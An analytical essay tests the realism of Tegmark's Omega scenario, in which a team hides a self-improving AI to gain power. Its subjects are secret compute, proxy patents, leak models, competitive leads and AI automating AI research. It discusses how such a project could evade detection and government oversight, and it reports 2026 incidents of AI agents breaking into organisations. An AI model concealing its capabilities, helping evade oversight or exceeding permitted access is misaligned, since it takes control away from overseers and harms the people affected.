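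This is a clever way to teach people while hiding who is teaching them, but the reports are about physical effects that nobody has observed before. Prometheus has no laboratory, so it must have made up any measurements in them. If the reports contain only theory, readers will wonder how a distant colleague got so many things right without an experiment.

A good scientist would want to speak to the colleague credited with the discovery, see the original data and perhaps borrow a sample. Prometheus could answer emails under an invented name, but it couldn't send a sample of a material that nobody had made. The Omegas could ban contact between sites, as the Manhattan Project often did, but wartime scientists knew there was a military reason for the secrecy. Staff at a battery company would expect to meet the person behind its most important discovery.

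### Patents in the names of people who invented nothing

The Omegas file their inventions with the world's patent offices through proxies. Most countries publish a patent application 18 months after the first filing, and it must describe the invention in enough detail for a specialist to reproduce it. Applicants in the United States can avoid publication at that stage only by forgoing patents abroad, which wouldn't suit a plan to dominate world technology. The team sensibly keeps its best computer hardware secret instead of patenting it.

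Patent filings could also expose the group, because patent databases are public and researchers constantly search them for trends. Dozens of unknown companies making historic discoveries in unrelated fields within a year or two would stand out, even if nobody could prove a connection.

Each application also has to name an inventor. Stephen Thaler, who failed to get copyright for his AI's picture, also named an AI as the inventor on patent applications. He lost in a US appeals court in 2022 and in the UK Supreme Court in 2023. An invention made with the help of AI can still get a US patent, but only if a person conceived it.

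In the tale, no person came up with the inventions. The engineers credit colleagues at another site who don't exist. Patent offices rarely investigate who had an idea, so many applications would probably succeed. The risk comes when a patent proves valuable and a competitor challenges it, because the competitor's lawyers can question the supposed inventor under oath. Naming the wrong inventor can invalidate a US patent, and knowingly signing a false declaration is a crime.

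Courts have investigated who was behind patent proxies before. In 2022, Colm Connolly, a federal judge in Delaware, began asking who really controlled several small companies that were suing others over patents. The listed owner of one ran a food truck in Texas. He had little to do with the lawsuits and expected only a small share of any money they brought in.

The US government also reviews patent applications for inventions that might affect national security. It can order the applicant to keep an invention secret, and more than 6,000 such orders are in force. A 1971 list of sensitive technologies even included solar cells with an efficiency above 20%. If the Omegas applied for American patents, they would be sending their best work to the kind of officials they fear most.

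### How fast people can learn to build things

Tegmark accepts that research normally takes years because people have to learn from many failed attempts. He writes that Prometheus already knows the next steps, so the only limit is how quickly people can learn to understand and build the right things. This assumes that Prometheus can work out the answers from existing data, and that building and testing take little time once people know what to do.

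The second assumption is easier to check. Suppose a project needs *D* days of thinking and *P* days of building, testing and waiting, one after the other. An AI that thinks *k* times as fast cuts the total from *D* + *P* to *D*/*k* + *P*, so the project still takes at least *P* days however large *k* becomes.

Moderna's Covid vaccine had an unusually small *D*. The company and US government scientists settled on its design on January 13, 2020, two days after Chinese scientists published the virus's genetic sequence. American regulators allowed its emergency use 340 days later, on December 18. Prometheus could have saved at most two days on the design. The rest of the process was already exceptionally fast, because governments had paid for production before the trial results were in and so many people were catching the virus that the trial could measure protection within months.

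Rentosertib, an experimental drug for a lung disease, is a more ordinary example. The company Insilico Medicine used AI to choose the drug's biological target and the molecule. Getting from the target to a candidate for further testing took about 18 months. Safety tests and early trials took nearly four more years and led to a promising 12-week study of 71 patients, but the drug had still not been approved. Even if Prometheus had done the first 18 months of work instantly, the whole process would still have taken more than two-thirds as long.

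In the tale, a Boston company and a Californian one announce Phase II trials of a weight-loss drug and a cancer drug. Phase II is the middle stage of testing in people. Tegmark gives no dates, and neither drug legally goes on sale, so this part of the story is more cautious than it first appears. Starting a Phase II trial within two years of designing a drug would be quick but possible.

Prometheus could help more by choosing better drugs to test. Only about 8% of drugs that enter human trials in the United States win approval, so companies test about 12 or 13 for every one that succeeds. If Prometheus were always right, the Omegas would need to test only one drug for each approval. That would save them a lot of money, but the drug would still have to go through each trial.

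The Boston company also claims that its weight-loss drug has no side effects, but it could not prove this quickly, however intelligent its AGI was. If nobody among *n* patients suffers a particular harm, statisticians can be about 95% confident that the true risk is below 3/*n*. A trial of 300 people can therefore only rule out harms that affect more than about one person in 100. To lower that limit to one in 10,000, the company would have to test 30,000 people, and it would have to follow them for five years to find harms that take that long to appear.

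John VerWey, a researcher at Georgetown University, found that chip factories built between 1990 and 2020 took an average of about 680 days from the start of construction to production. The Omegas have their new computer hardware within two years, or 730 days. Building a factory at the average pace would leave them about 50 days for everything else, including finding a site and inventing the hardware. They could buy an existing factory, but an advanced chip still takes about three months to make. If each improvement depended on tests of the previous chip, they would get at most eight rounds of improvement in two years.

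Large computer centres can be built much faster. In 2024, Elon Musk's company xAI got its first Colossus supercomputer running in 122 days, inside an old factory in Memphis. The Omegas' data centres also use standard parts already made by other companies, so Tegmark's schedule for them is believable.

Some of his other inventions would require changes to existing infrastructure. The South Korean battery stores twice as much energy as a normal laptop battery and charges in under a minute. A normal one holds about 60 watt-hours, so the new one would need more than 7 kilowatts while charging, around four times what an ordinary American socket can supply. Prometheus could teach engineers to make the battery, but customers' houses would need rewiring to charge it that quickly.

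## Keeping the computers and the people secret

Even if nobody can trace the companies' owners, the Omegas will lose their secret if someone notices their computers or a team member talks. Computers take up space and use electricity, so outsiders can look for them. Outsiders can't see what team members know, but any member can decide to share it.

### What $1 million a day can rent

In the version Nautilus printed, Prometheus starts in one vast room full of racks. The team rents more computers from Amazon and later builds its own, partly because its cloud bills might attract attention.

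By the end of the first weekend, the Omegas are spending most of $1 million a day on rented computing. The full $1 million, or about $41,667 an hour, would rent about 16,700 processors day and night at $2.50 per processor-hour.

Real prices in 2026 varied widely around that figure. The usual yardstick is Nvidia's H100, an AI chip from 2022. EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026) gives both prices from completed deals and advertised rates for mid-October. The table also uses one-year contract prices from SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage*, the cloud company Nebius's new rates from Asianet Newsable's *NBIS Stock Rallies As Neocloud Operator Hikes Prices*, and prices for a newer chip from EconoTimes' *B200 Implied GPU Rental Price Rises 4.7% as B300 Falls 5.7%* (2026).

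| Chip and type of price | Dollars per hour | Chips for $1 million a day |
|---|---|---|
| H100, one-year contract, October 2025 | 1.70 | about 24,500 |
| H100, one-year contract, March 2026 | 2.35 | about 17,700 |
| H100, completed rentals, October 2026 | 2.74 | about 15,200 |
| H100, median advertised rate, October 2026 | 3.53 | about 11,800 |
| H100, Nebius on demand, October 2026 | 4.50 | about 9,300 |
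| B200, November 2026 | 9.52 | about 4,400 |

In late 2017, Amazon charged $3.06 an hour to rent its best AI chip. At that price, Tegmark's $1 million would have rented about 13,600 of them for a day, each much slower than an H100.

Finding that many chips could be harder than paying for them. In early 2026, SemiAnalysis reported that on-demand capacity had sold out for every type of AI chip. So the Omegas would have had to negotiate contracts, and a cloud company renting out 15,000 chips would want to know who the customer was.

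Most rental contracts are private, according to Interfax's *Platts начнет публиковать индикаторы стоимости вычислительных мощностей для ИИ*, so the Omegas' contracts would probably stay private too. The price agency Platts began publishing daily rental prices on December 4, 2026, but average prices don't identify customers. Very large tenants still attract notice. Sen, in *Elon Musk's SpaceX Slashes Nvidia Blackwell GPU Rental Rates*, cites a report that Anthropic wouldn't renew its lease on about 50,000 H200 chips. That lease was roughly three times the size of the Omegas' order, which they could also split among several cloud companies.

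### One room or a power station

An H100 uses up to 700 watts, and its share of the server, network and cooling roughly doubles that to 1.4 kilowatts. 15,200 of them therefore need about 21 megawatts. xAI's Colossus 2, near Memphis, was first in Epoch AI's September 2026 ranking of the largest AI data centres, at about 946 megawatts, or 45 times as much.

Newer chips would make the Omegas' computers even easier to hide. Nvidia sells chips of the B200's generation in racks of 72, so 4,400 would fill about 61 racks. These would fit in a room the size of a tennis court, although the building would need about 9 megawatts of power and extensive plumbing for cooling. A large technology company could have such a room without attracting outside attention.

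The Omegas' computers would soon outgrow the room. After three months, the studio takes in $100 million a day. If the Omegas spent a tenth of that on computing at October 2026 prices, they would be using about 152,000 H100s and 213 megawatts of power.

The Omegas' "green data centers" run largely on solar power. Solar panels average about a quarter of their maximum output, so supplying 213 megawatts around the clock would take about 850 megawatts of panels, plus batteries for the night. At about five acres per megawatt, the panels would cover more than 4,000 acres, or about 17 square kilometres. The Omegas could divide them among several countries and avoid asking for large grid connections, but solar farms are among the easiest power sources to see from above.

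### How outsiders find data centres

Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* describes a public database of estimates of the computing power in large data centers, based on satellite images, building permits and other open sources. Epoch's staff buy existing satellite images, order new ones and search free ones from the Sentinel-2 satellites.

Epoch AI sometimes starts its search for a data centre with only a county. According to its *Methodology*, it read that Amazon had data centres in Madison County, Mississippi, then looked through images of the area. It found a large patch of freshly cleared land and recognised the buildings from Amazon's other sites.

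Cooling equipment reveals a building's purpose and size. TechSpot explains that AI chips produce so much heat that this equipment usually stands on the roof or around the walls, where satellites can photograph it. Power supplies are also hard to hide. Epoch's researchers could see that xAI had put gas turbines for Colossus 2 across the state line in Mississippi, possibly to get permission faster. In 2025, the Southern Environmental Law Center used aerial thermal images to show at least 33 turbines running at xAI's first Memphis site, although the company had applied for a permit for 15.

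Outsiders have plenty of time to look for a large data centre before it opens. The large sites in Epoch's database take between just over a year and about 3.6 years to go from construction to operation, according to GlobeSt's *A New Map Tracks the Race to Build Massive AI Data Centers* (2026). SemiAnalysis also sells businesses a data-centre model based partly on satellite images, as Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* notes.

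But these methods miss a lot. 404 Media's *Researchers Are Hunting America for Hidden Datacenters* quotes Epoch's estimate that its map covered about 15% of the AI computing power that chipmakers had delivered by November 2025. Disclosure rules differ from state to state, and Epoch was looking for the biggest sites. A 21-megawatt building could easily escape attention. It would also fall below the 75-megawatt threshold in a 2025 Texas law that sets special rules for large electricity users.

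Chip sales can also be traced, because Nvidia dominates the market and its dealers know where they ship. At around $30,000 each, 15,200 H100s would cost about $456 million. However, the Center for a New American Security, a think tank in Washington, estimated that smugglers got between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips into China in 2024, despite US export controls. Outsiders knew about the smuggling but often didn't know who had the chips.

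A satellite also can't show what a computer is calculating. Google negotiated for a data centre in Midlothian, Texas, under the name Sharka LLC, and local people learned only later which company was behind it. The Omegas' neighbours and staff would correctly believe the building was a data centre, but finding it wouldn't tell them about Prometheus, even if good ownership registers replaced the weak ones.

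A leading AI project could therefore still look like one room if that were all it needed, but today's leading developers use far more. The 45-fold difference in power overstates the gap, because SpaceX, which owns xAI, also rents computing to competitors. Even so, a secret team with 21 megawatts would have to get much more out of each chip than anyone else. Tegmark gives the Omegas that advantage when Prometheus rewrites itself on the first Friday. Without it, they would need buildings that people could find.

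### The chance that somebody talks

The physicist David Robert Grimes devised a simple model of how long a secret lasts. It covers only leaks by people who know the secret, whether they talk on purpose or by accident, and leaves out discovery by anyone else. In Grimes (2016), in *On the Viability of Conspiratorial Beliefs*, the chance that the secret has leaked after *t* years is

*L* = 1 − e^(−*t*(1 − (1 − *p*)^*N*))

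*N* people know the secret, and each has a chance *p* of giving it away in any one year. The chance that nobody does is (1 − *p*)^*N*, so the chance that at least one person does is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*N*. The model uses this as the yearly rate of leaks.

Grimes estimated *p* from three scandals: the National Security Agency's internet surveillance programme, PRISM; the Tuskegee study, in which US health officials left Black men with syphilis untreated; and bad forensic science at the FBI. He assumed that each scandal had at least an even chance of coming out by the time it did.

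| Scandal | People counted | Years until exposure | Estimated yearly chance per person |
|---|---|---|---|
| PRISM | 30,000 | 6 | 4.09 in a million |
| Tuskegee | 6,700 | 25 | 4.20 in a million |
| FBI forensics | 500 | 6 | 245 in a million |

Tegmark doesn't say how many Omegas there are. If 50 people know about Prometheus, the chance of a leak within two years ranges from 0.04% at the lowest of these rates to 2.4% at the highest. With 5,000 people, the range is 4% to 76%.

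The number of people who know the Omegas' secret would probably grow during those years. *Medical disinformation and the unviable nature of COVID-19 conspiracy theories* (Grimes, 2021) gives a version of the model that adds up the risk as that number changes. If it rose steadily from 50 to 5,000 over two years, the chance of a leak would be between about 2% and 57%.

Under the model, the Omegas' way of organising the work helps keep the secret, because the thousands of people who work for their companies don't know about Prometheus and so don't count towards *N*. But if each of 50 Omegas confided in one partner or friend who was no more likely to talk than an Omega, *N* would double and the highest estimate would almost double, to nearly 5%.

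### Problems with the numbers

The arithmetic is also flawed. The model uses the yearly chance of a leak as the expected number of leaks a year, so that number can't exceed one, however many people are involved. Under the model, even a secret known to a billion people would take about three years to reach a 95% chance of exposure. If we instead multiply together each person's chance of staying quiet, the upper figure for 5,000 people over two years rises from 76% to 91%, but the figure for 50 people barely changes.

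A reader found a different mistake soon after the 2016 paper came out. In *Basic mathematical flaw in the methods section*, nmrqip (2016) pointed out that some of the paper's curves showed the chance of exposure falling over time, as if a leaked secret could become secret again. Grimes accepted the correction. The mistake affected only groups that shrink, and the 2021 version fixes it.

The data are a bigger problem. Hagen (2022), in *Do Conspiracies Tend to Fail?*, objects that all three cases are secrets that came out. The sample can't include successful secrets, because nobody knows about them, so the true chance of a leak may be lower than the model's estimate.

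Grimes's way of counting people pushes the estimate in the other direction. To give conspirators the benefit of the doubt, he counted the NSA's entire staff as knowing about PRISM, although he accepted that far fewer probably did. If only 300 had known, the same calculation would make each person's yearly chance of leaking 100 times as high. Nobody knows how far the two errors cancel out.

The philosopher M Dentith, whom Hagen cites, adds that the people who exposed these scandals weren't conspirators. Frederic Whitehurst reported fraud at the FBI laboratory that he hadn't taken part in, and Peter Buxtun learned of the Tuskegee study through his job in public health. The Tuskegee researchers had published their work in medical journals. The Omegas therefore have more reason to worry about colleagues on the edge of the project than one would expect from the model. An engineer who wonders where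 the reports come from has made no promise to the team and risks nothing by asking.

Britain's wartime codebreakers at Bletchley Park show how long a large group can keep a secret. Around 10,000 people worked there, and the British public learned what they had done only in 1974, nearly 30 years after the war. The secret had about a 31% chance of lasting that long at Grimes's lowest leak rate, and almost none at his highest. But one of the staff, John Cairncross, passed decoded messages to the Soviet Union during the war. The Omegas fear governments more than newspapers, so a spy could ruin their plan even if the public never found out.

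Leaks don't always end a secret, either. Hagen points out that rumours and even confessions often fail to convince people, and that many plots need only temporary secrecy. In the tale, people speculate that the media company has strong AI. Its spokespeople respond by repeating the cover stories, and this mostly works.

Something similar happened at OpenAI in November 2023, when Reuters reported that some of its researchers had written to the board about a powerful discovery called Q*. About ten months later, OpenAI released o1, a reasoning model that press reports traced to Q*. People who followed the news had heard the name Q* by then, but few outsiders knew what it meant.

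### What insiders can now report

New laws have made it safer for some insiders to talk. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, which took effect on January 1, 2026, protects AI developers' staff who handle serious safety risks. Developers may not punish them for telling the authorities about a specific and substantial danger to the public. Developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue must also let these staff report concerns anonymously inside the company.

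The law might not apply to the Omegas at first, because it covers only developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ calculations. At 40% of their top speed, 15,200 H100s would take about 190 days to do that many. A team whose advantage was needing very little computing could stay below the limit for a long time.

An Omega would also have to decide what to report. Building AGI in secret isn't itself a crime in most places, but using thousands of false identities or signing false patent declarations can be. California's general whistleblower law protects employees who report what they reasonably believe to be illegal, whatever their job. In the European Union, whistleblower protection has covered breaches of the AI Act since August 2, 2026.

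Money may tempt people more than legal protection does. The US tax authority pays informants 15% to 30% of what it collects in large cases, and in 2012 it gave the former UBS banker Bradley Birkenfeld $104 million. An accountant at one of the shell companies who knew nothing about Prometheus could still earn at least $150 million by helping the authority recover $1 billion. All three of Grimes's scandals came to light without a reward like that, so his rates may be too low for a secret with this much taxable income.

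### How long the incidents of 2026 stayed hidden

The public learned of the 2026 break-ins by AI agents only after delays, which give some idea of how long a laboratory's problems can stay hidden.

On July 16, Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data, disclosed an attack that had ended three days earlier. On July 20, OpenAI concluded that its own agents had probably carried it out. On July 30, Anthropic disclosed that its models had broken into three organisations during tests dating back to April. The public learned only in September that an AI agent had accessed an Australian Medicare portal in June.

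Hugging Face noticed quickly because it was the victim and could examine its own systems. The slower disclosures took up to about three months, which is how long the Omegas' studio takes to go from opening to earning $100 million a day. All of these incidents left traces on someone else's computers, but if Prometheus's box works, there is no victim to report anything. As with Grimes's scandals, we can measure the delay only for incidents that became public.

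### Whether governments would notice

In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom expects a powerful state to try to nationalise a project on its own territory once it thinks the project is close to an intelligence explosion. It might use theft, kidnapping or force against a project abroad. The Omegas' chief executive fears nearly the same thing.

Bostrom thought intelligence agencies weren't looking very hard in 2014, because few people believed such a machine was near. He expected this to change if respected scientists began to take the prospect seriously. Tracking only the leading project would then be fairly easy, since an agency could concentrate on a handful of well-funded ones. It could also find most of the talented researchers through their papers, degrees and contacts.

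Bostrom thinks a project that was secret from the start would be harder to detect. Ordinary software development could serve as its cover. Only experts who examined the code would discover its real purpose, and there are too few of them to inspect every company. Governments might also misjudge which breakthroughs matter, or ignore good advice. He recalls how hard physicists had to work to interest President Roosevelt in the atomic bomb. He concludes that intelligence agencies could miss such a project completely.

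Some of this has dated. Bostrom argued that AI research would be hard to monitor because it required little more than a personal computer, and that a project needing a lot of equipment would be easier to spot. Leading AI developers now need enormous amounts of it. Governments are also paying attention, and official institutes in Britain and the United States test some models before release.

The Omegas would still be hard to catch, because they work inside a company that already has AI researchers and computers. An agency would probably have the company on its list, but it would then have to figure out that the team to watch is the one everyone regards as dreamers.

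### AI that never leaves its developer

The secret room in the story may matter less than the company around it. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025), a report by Apollo Research, a British organisation that tests AI models for deceptive behaviour, examines what could happen when developers use their most advanced systems internally before releasing them, or without releasing them at all. The public might know about the company, its buildings and its older products, but not how capable its best system had become.

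Apollo is particularly concerned about AI that does AI research, the process behind Good's intelligence explosion. Outsiders have so far been able to follow AI progress through public releases, but this process could speed it up out of their sight. Apollo warns that an AI company might lose control of its AI, or gain so much economic and political power that it could threaten democracy before anyone noticed. The second danger is essentially the plot of the Omega tale.

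The report argues that this could happen but doesn't show that any company has done it. The secret it describes may also get easier to keep, because if AI takes over more of the research, fewer people need to know what the newest system can do. In Grimes's model, halving a small group roughly halves its chance of a leak.

Apollo recommends that companies decide in advance who may use a powerful internal system and for what, set up a board to oversee its use, and share key information with selected parts of government. It points out that other dangerous industries face rules long before they sell anything. For example, laboratories need permission to handle certain germs even if they never make a product from them.

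California's 2026 law goes some way towards this. Large developers must send the state's emergency services office a summary of their assessments of catastrophic risks from using their own models internally, normally every three months. The company writes the summary itself, so a chief executive who was in on the secret could leave Prometheus out. The maximum fine is $1 million per violation, and the Omegas supposedly earn that much from microwork in a day.

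## The lead over rivals that the stories assume

Keeping Prometheus secret helps the Omegas only while nobody else has anything like it. A rival with a similar machine could undercut their films, file the same patents first, or announce that such machines exist. The Omegas launch early because they fear such a rival, but none appears after the launch. In the version Nautilus printed, they compete only with ordinary media and technology companies for more than two years.

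### Hanson's objections

The economist Robin Hanson reviewed Tegmark's book in *Tegmark’s Book of Foom* (2017). "Foom" is a nickname for an intelligence explosion that takes hours or days. Hanson thought the whole book depended on this idea and was surprised by how little of its 350 pages argued for it. He listed several things that must all be true for the Omegas to succeed.

The lead that these stories assume would require a simple, general, undiscovered method for making a computer much more intelligent. A computer using it would first get better at improving itself and only then learn particular jobs. Hanson objects that people don't learn this way. Students mostly pick up specific skills, and many can't apply what they heard in a lecture to a slightly different exam question a month later.

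Tegmark's guess has held up better than Hanson might have expected. In June 2017, about two months before the book came out, Google researchers published the transformer, a fairly simple design that most language models still use. Models built on it learned to translate, program and write poems largely by predicting text. But they improved over years rather than hours, and their abilities are uneven. Fable 5, for example, can do expert-level programming but completes only about 16% of the freelance projects in the Remote Labor Index.

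The method must also work with modest hardware and little data about each task. Hanson points out that Prometheus learns half of Mechanical Turk's task categories in about ten hours without large records of how people did them. He is a little unfair about the resources, since the Omegas have a vast room full of computers and a copy of much of the web. He was also wrong about the data, because language models have shown that general text can replace a lot of task-specific data. But he was right about the hardware, since those models have needed far more than Tegmark gave Prometheus.

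Finally, the stories require one small team to find the method, keep it secret and remain the only team with it for years. Hanson replies that technology has mostly improved gradually and that teams have usually had only modest leads. The closest precedent he can think of is our ancestors' ability to talk, reason and copy one another, and even with that ability humans took roughly a million years to take over the world. The transformer is evidence for his view on this point, because Google published the design and competitors built their businesses on it.

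Hanson gives no probabilities, but a story that depends on several uncertain assumptions can be very unlikely. If each of these three had a one-in-three chance of being true, given that the earlier ones were true, the chance of all three would be about 4%.

Tegmark had already accepted some of this in the chapter on intelligence explosions that Hanson quotes. He says that in all his scenarios of this kind, AI goes from below human level to far above it in days, and a single group or machine ends up controlling the Earth. He calls the likelihood of both "a major controversy" and spends the rest of the chapter on slower changes and worlds with several powers. He also agrees that other companies could catch up if the process took decades.

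Tegmark says that people who are sure something won't happen should be humble about how little we know. Our ignorance is a good reason to take the Omega tale seriously, but it doesn't make the tale likely. Hanson accepts that a team with a fast enough method could stay ahead, but he objects that this isn't evidence that such a method exists.

Tegmark also suspects that a world with several superintelligent machines wouldn't last, because whoever thought they had the strongest one might attack first. If he is right, giving the Omegas a rival could make their world more dangerous without stopping one side from winning.

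### How large a lead would be enough

Kokotajlo (2019) argued in *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage* that one project could gain the ability to take over the world even without a sudden explosion. He imagined AI causing changes like those of the Industrial Revolution, but 10 to 100 times as fast. He thought that at several points in the past 300 years, the strongest country could have conquered the whole world as it had been 30 years earlier. He asked readers to imagine the Germany of 1939 fighting the world of 1910.

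If everything happens 10 to 100 times as fast, a 30-year lead shrinks to between three years and about four months. Kokotajlo thought a project could plausibly get that far ahead, and put the chance of one gaining such a decisive advantage at 30% or more. He expected leading companies to "go quiet" at some point, using everyone else's discoveries while keeping their own secret. They could live on money from investors or a parent company for about five years. He didn't think spies would necessarily ruin the plan, since the Soviet Union had spies inside the Manhattan Project and still needed four more years to build its first bomb.

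Kokotajlo later withdrew the argument in *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA* ("decisive strategic advantage"), explaining that he had confused a lead in ideas with a lead in time. The time a rival needs to reach the leader's current position is the number of ideas it lacks divided by the number it finds each year. If the leader has 30 secret ideas and its nearest rival finds ten a year, the lead is three years. If AI makes everyone ten times as productive, the same 30 ideas give a lead of less than four months, and the leader would need 300 to stay three years ahead.

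Kokotajlo compares two projects that keep all their ideas secret to identical cars speeding up on the way to a motorway. If one car starts three seconds earlier, the distance between them grows, but the first car stays three seconds ahead. If 90% of the leader's new ideas come from public research instead, it is as if a strong wind were pushing both cars, and the gap in seconds becomes much smaller.

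The Omegas would suffer less from this than a normal company, because Prometheus does nearly all of their research after the launch. But they would keep only the lead they had on the first Friday. If the next team were seven weeks behind and its machine worked equally well, it would reach version 10 seven weeks after Prometheus.

Prometheus would be far more capable by then, but that wouldn't protect the studio. The rival could compete using a weaker system, as long as people enjoyed its films as much as the studio's. The Omegas' first films came from a machine less than two weeks old. Extra intelligence would help more with inventions and politics, where the Omegas don't become powerful until much later.

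Kokotajlo still thought that a corporation doing 30% of the important research at the start of a takeoff lasting several years would probably have enough of an advantage. He expected it to gain control much as the Omegas do, through lobbying and activism helped by AI, and perhaps some dirty tricks, rather than by fighting a war against the US government.

### How long real leads last

Epoch AI combines more than 50 tests into one score for each AI model, the Epoch Capabilities Index. GPT-4 had the top score for 352 days, until Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus overtook it in February 2024. Epoch AI counts 17 leading models from then until June 2026, and their median time in the lead was about seven weeks.

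The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year* describes the lead as changing hands 17 times, but some of those changes were between models from the same company. OpenAI's o1-mini led for 96 days from September 2024, and OpenAI's o1 then led for another 98, so OpenAI stayed ahead for more than six months.

The top score has passed from one company to another 12 times since GPT-4 came out, according to the website Globaia, which uses Epoch AI's data. Excluding GPT-4's year in the lead, a company held the top score for an average of ten to twelve weeks, depending on when in 2026 the count ends. Some of the changes in leader came from tiny increases, because Epoch AI counts any rise in the top score. In June 2026, Claude Fable 5 came within 0.3 points of the leader, GPT-5.5 Pro, but the uncertainty range for each model's score was more than ten points wide.

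To see how long everyone else needs to catch up, rather than how long a leader stays on top, we can look at open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. For each day from January 1 to May 28, 2026, Epoch AI took the best open-weight model and found the most recent date on which the best model of any kind hadn't been clearly better. The gap averaged four months, or six if the open-weight model had to score higher than the model it was catching up with.

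How far open-weight models trail the frontier depends on the task. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* puts the gap at six to seven months for cyber skills in October 2026, and at about seven months on a test that uses photos of IKEA furniture being assembled. Britain's AI Security Institute estimated a gap of four to seven months for cyber skills, down from six to ten months, according to The Decoder's *Open-weight models now match frontier cyber performance from just four months ago*. Epoch AI also found that Chinese models have trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, with a range of four to 14 months.

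We can compare these gaps with the Omegas' schedule by counting time from launch day. For the table, we again assume that the studio's revenue grows steadily between Tegmark's figures and then stays at $100 million a day.

| Real gap | Length | What the Omegas have by then |
|---|---|---|
| Typical stay at the top for one model | 7 weeks | A studio earning about $16 million a day, and about $300 million in total revenue |
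| Lag of open-weight models in early 2026 | 4 months | $100 million a day, and about $4.9 billion in total |
| Average lag of Chinese models | 7 months | About $14 billion in total |
| GPT-4's time at the top | Nearly 12 months | The first free news channels |
| Longest lag of Chinese models | 14 months | News channels still winning viewers' trust |

A four-month lead is long enough to build the media company, but none of these leads would last the two years that the Omegas need to finish their computer hardware and begin their political campaign. By then, much weaker competitors might have caught up too. In 2025, Epoch AI found that models small enough to run on a home computer's graphics card performed as well as the best models from a year or less earlier.

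A secret lead might last longer than a public one. SemiAnalysis describes how competitors study a successful new model, work out how its developer made it, and copy the main advances. They also use distillation, which means training a model on another model's answers. SemiAnalysis found that open-weight models took half as long to catch up with each new generation as with the one before. The Omegas never let outsiders use Prometheus, so competitors can't study it directly or train on its answers, and the cartoons it makes don't reveal how to build it.

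The figures also leave out AI that companies haven't released. OpenAI finished training GPT-4 in August 2022, seven months before releasing it, and Claude 3 Opus publicly overtook it 18 months after that training ended. But Anthropic had also finished its model before releasing it, so it was less than 18 months behind.

The Omegas could use their first billions to make the lead last. They could hire their rivals' best researchers, buy up scarce computer chips or use their news channels to demand strict limits on AI research. Kokotajlo's review mentions that companies with a technological lead often lobby for rules that keep competitors out. None of the Omegas' seven slogans mentions AI, which is strange for a team that wants to stay the only one with a superintelligent machine.

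### AI that speeds up AI research

Measured leads may be a poor guide to future ones if AI starts doing most of the work of improving AI. The first company to reach that point could quickly pull ahead of the others, as the Omegas expect from Good's argument.

In September 2026, Anthropic published an index of how much of its AI research and development Claude leads under human supervision. The share rose from less than 1% in February to 26% in August. Anthropic used its own models for the ratings, so an outsider might get different numbers. Anthropic found no sustained doubling in the pace of progress.

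These results can both be true because, if AI does a share *s* of the work instantly and people do the rest at their usual speed, research goes 1/(1 − *s*) times as fast.

| Share of the work done by AI | Speed of research |
|---|---|
| 26% | 1.35 times as fast |
| 50% | 2 times |
| 90% | 10 times |
| 99% | 100 times |

Handing the last tenth of the work to AI speeds it up far more than handing over the first quarter, which makes little difference. A company that got from 90% to 99% a few months before its competitors could therefore gain much more than a few months' advantage. Real research would speed up less than this, because experiments take time to run on computers however quickly they are designed, and because the AI may be taking over tasks that weren't causing the delays.

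AI has already improved AI development, but only slightly as far as outsiders can measure. In May 2025, Google DeepMind described AlphaEvolve, a system that uses its Gemini models to search for better programs. AlphaEvolve sped up a calculation used in training Gemini, which cut the total training time by 1%. Halving the training time would take about 69 improvements of that size, whereas the fictional Prometheus finished its whole first redesign in an hour.

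Test scores don't settle whether progress is accelerating. On Epoch AI's index, OpenAI's o3 scored 147.1 in April 2025, GPT-5 Pro scored 150.5 in October, and GPT-5.5 Pro scored 161.3 the following April. OpenAI gained about three points in the first half-year and eleven in the second, but this apparent acceleration depends on GPT-5 Pro's score, which has an uncertainty range of about 147 to 157. If its true score was 154, the two gains were about equal.

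Faster research also doesn't automatically help the leader. If every developer has a similar AI doing its research, they all speed up together, and by Kokotajlo's reasoning a lead measured in months gets shorter. The Omegas avoid this because nobody else has Prometheus. Real developers sell coding AI to almost anyone, including their competitors' employees.

### Selling the machine instead of hiding it

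In spring 2019, the journalist Connie Loizos asked Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, how his company planned to make money. In an answer quoted in *AI Generated Business* (Merchant, 2024), Altman said OpenAI had never had any revenue and had "no idea" how it might get some. He said it had made investors a "soft promise" to build a generally intelligent system and then ask that system how to earn them a return. The audience laughed, and Altman told them he really believed it.

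Altman had described the same business plan as the Omegas, who get a detailed plan for growth from their AI, Prometheus, in its first week. OpenAI didn't wait for an AI to plan its business. It released ChatGPT in November 2022 and now charges people and companies to use its models. Merchant thinks AI companies rushed to develop their business models, partly because computing was getting so expensive.

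Selling access has been very lucrative. Merchant gives OpenAI's run rate, its current revenue scaled up to a full year, as $3.4 billion in mid-2024. In August 2026, The Business Times reported that it had passed $40 billion. On September 29, Axios put it near $70 billion, citing unnamed sources. A rise from $40 billion to $70 billion in 47 days would mean revenue was doubling about every two months. It seems more likely that the two figures measure different things, or that one of them was wrong or out of date.

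Merchant presents $850 million as a forecast of Anthropic's revenue for all of 2024, but the Reuters headline he cites is about the run rate expected at the end of that year. In August 2026, Reuters reported, citing one source, that Anthropic's run rate had passed $65 billion by the end of July.

If revenue grows from *A* to *B* in *t* months at a steady percentage rate, it doubles every *t*/log₂(*B*/*A*) months. This gives the following doubling times.

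| Business | Change in run rate | Time taken | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, using the August report | $3.4 billion to $40 billion | 26 months | About 7 months |
| OpenAI, using the September report | $3.4 billion to $70 billion | Nearly 28 months | About 6 months |
| Anthropic | $0.85 billion to $65 billion | 19 months | About 3 months |
| The Omegas' studio | $3.65 billion to $36.5 billion | 2 months | 18 days |

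In the first comparison, the Omegas' studio and OpenAI start and finish at almost the same size, but the studio takes two months and OpenAI took more than two years. Anthropic's revenue took about five times as long to double as the studio's. The figures for the real companies come from forecasts and press reports, but even an error of several billion dollars would hardly change the comparison.

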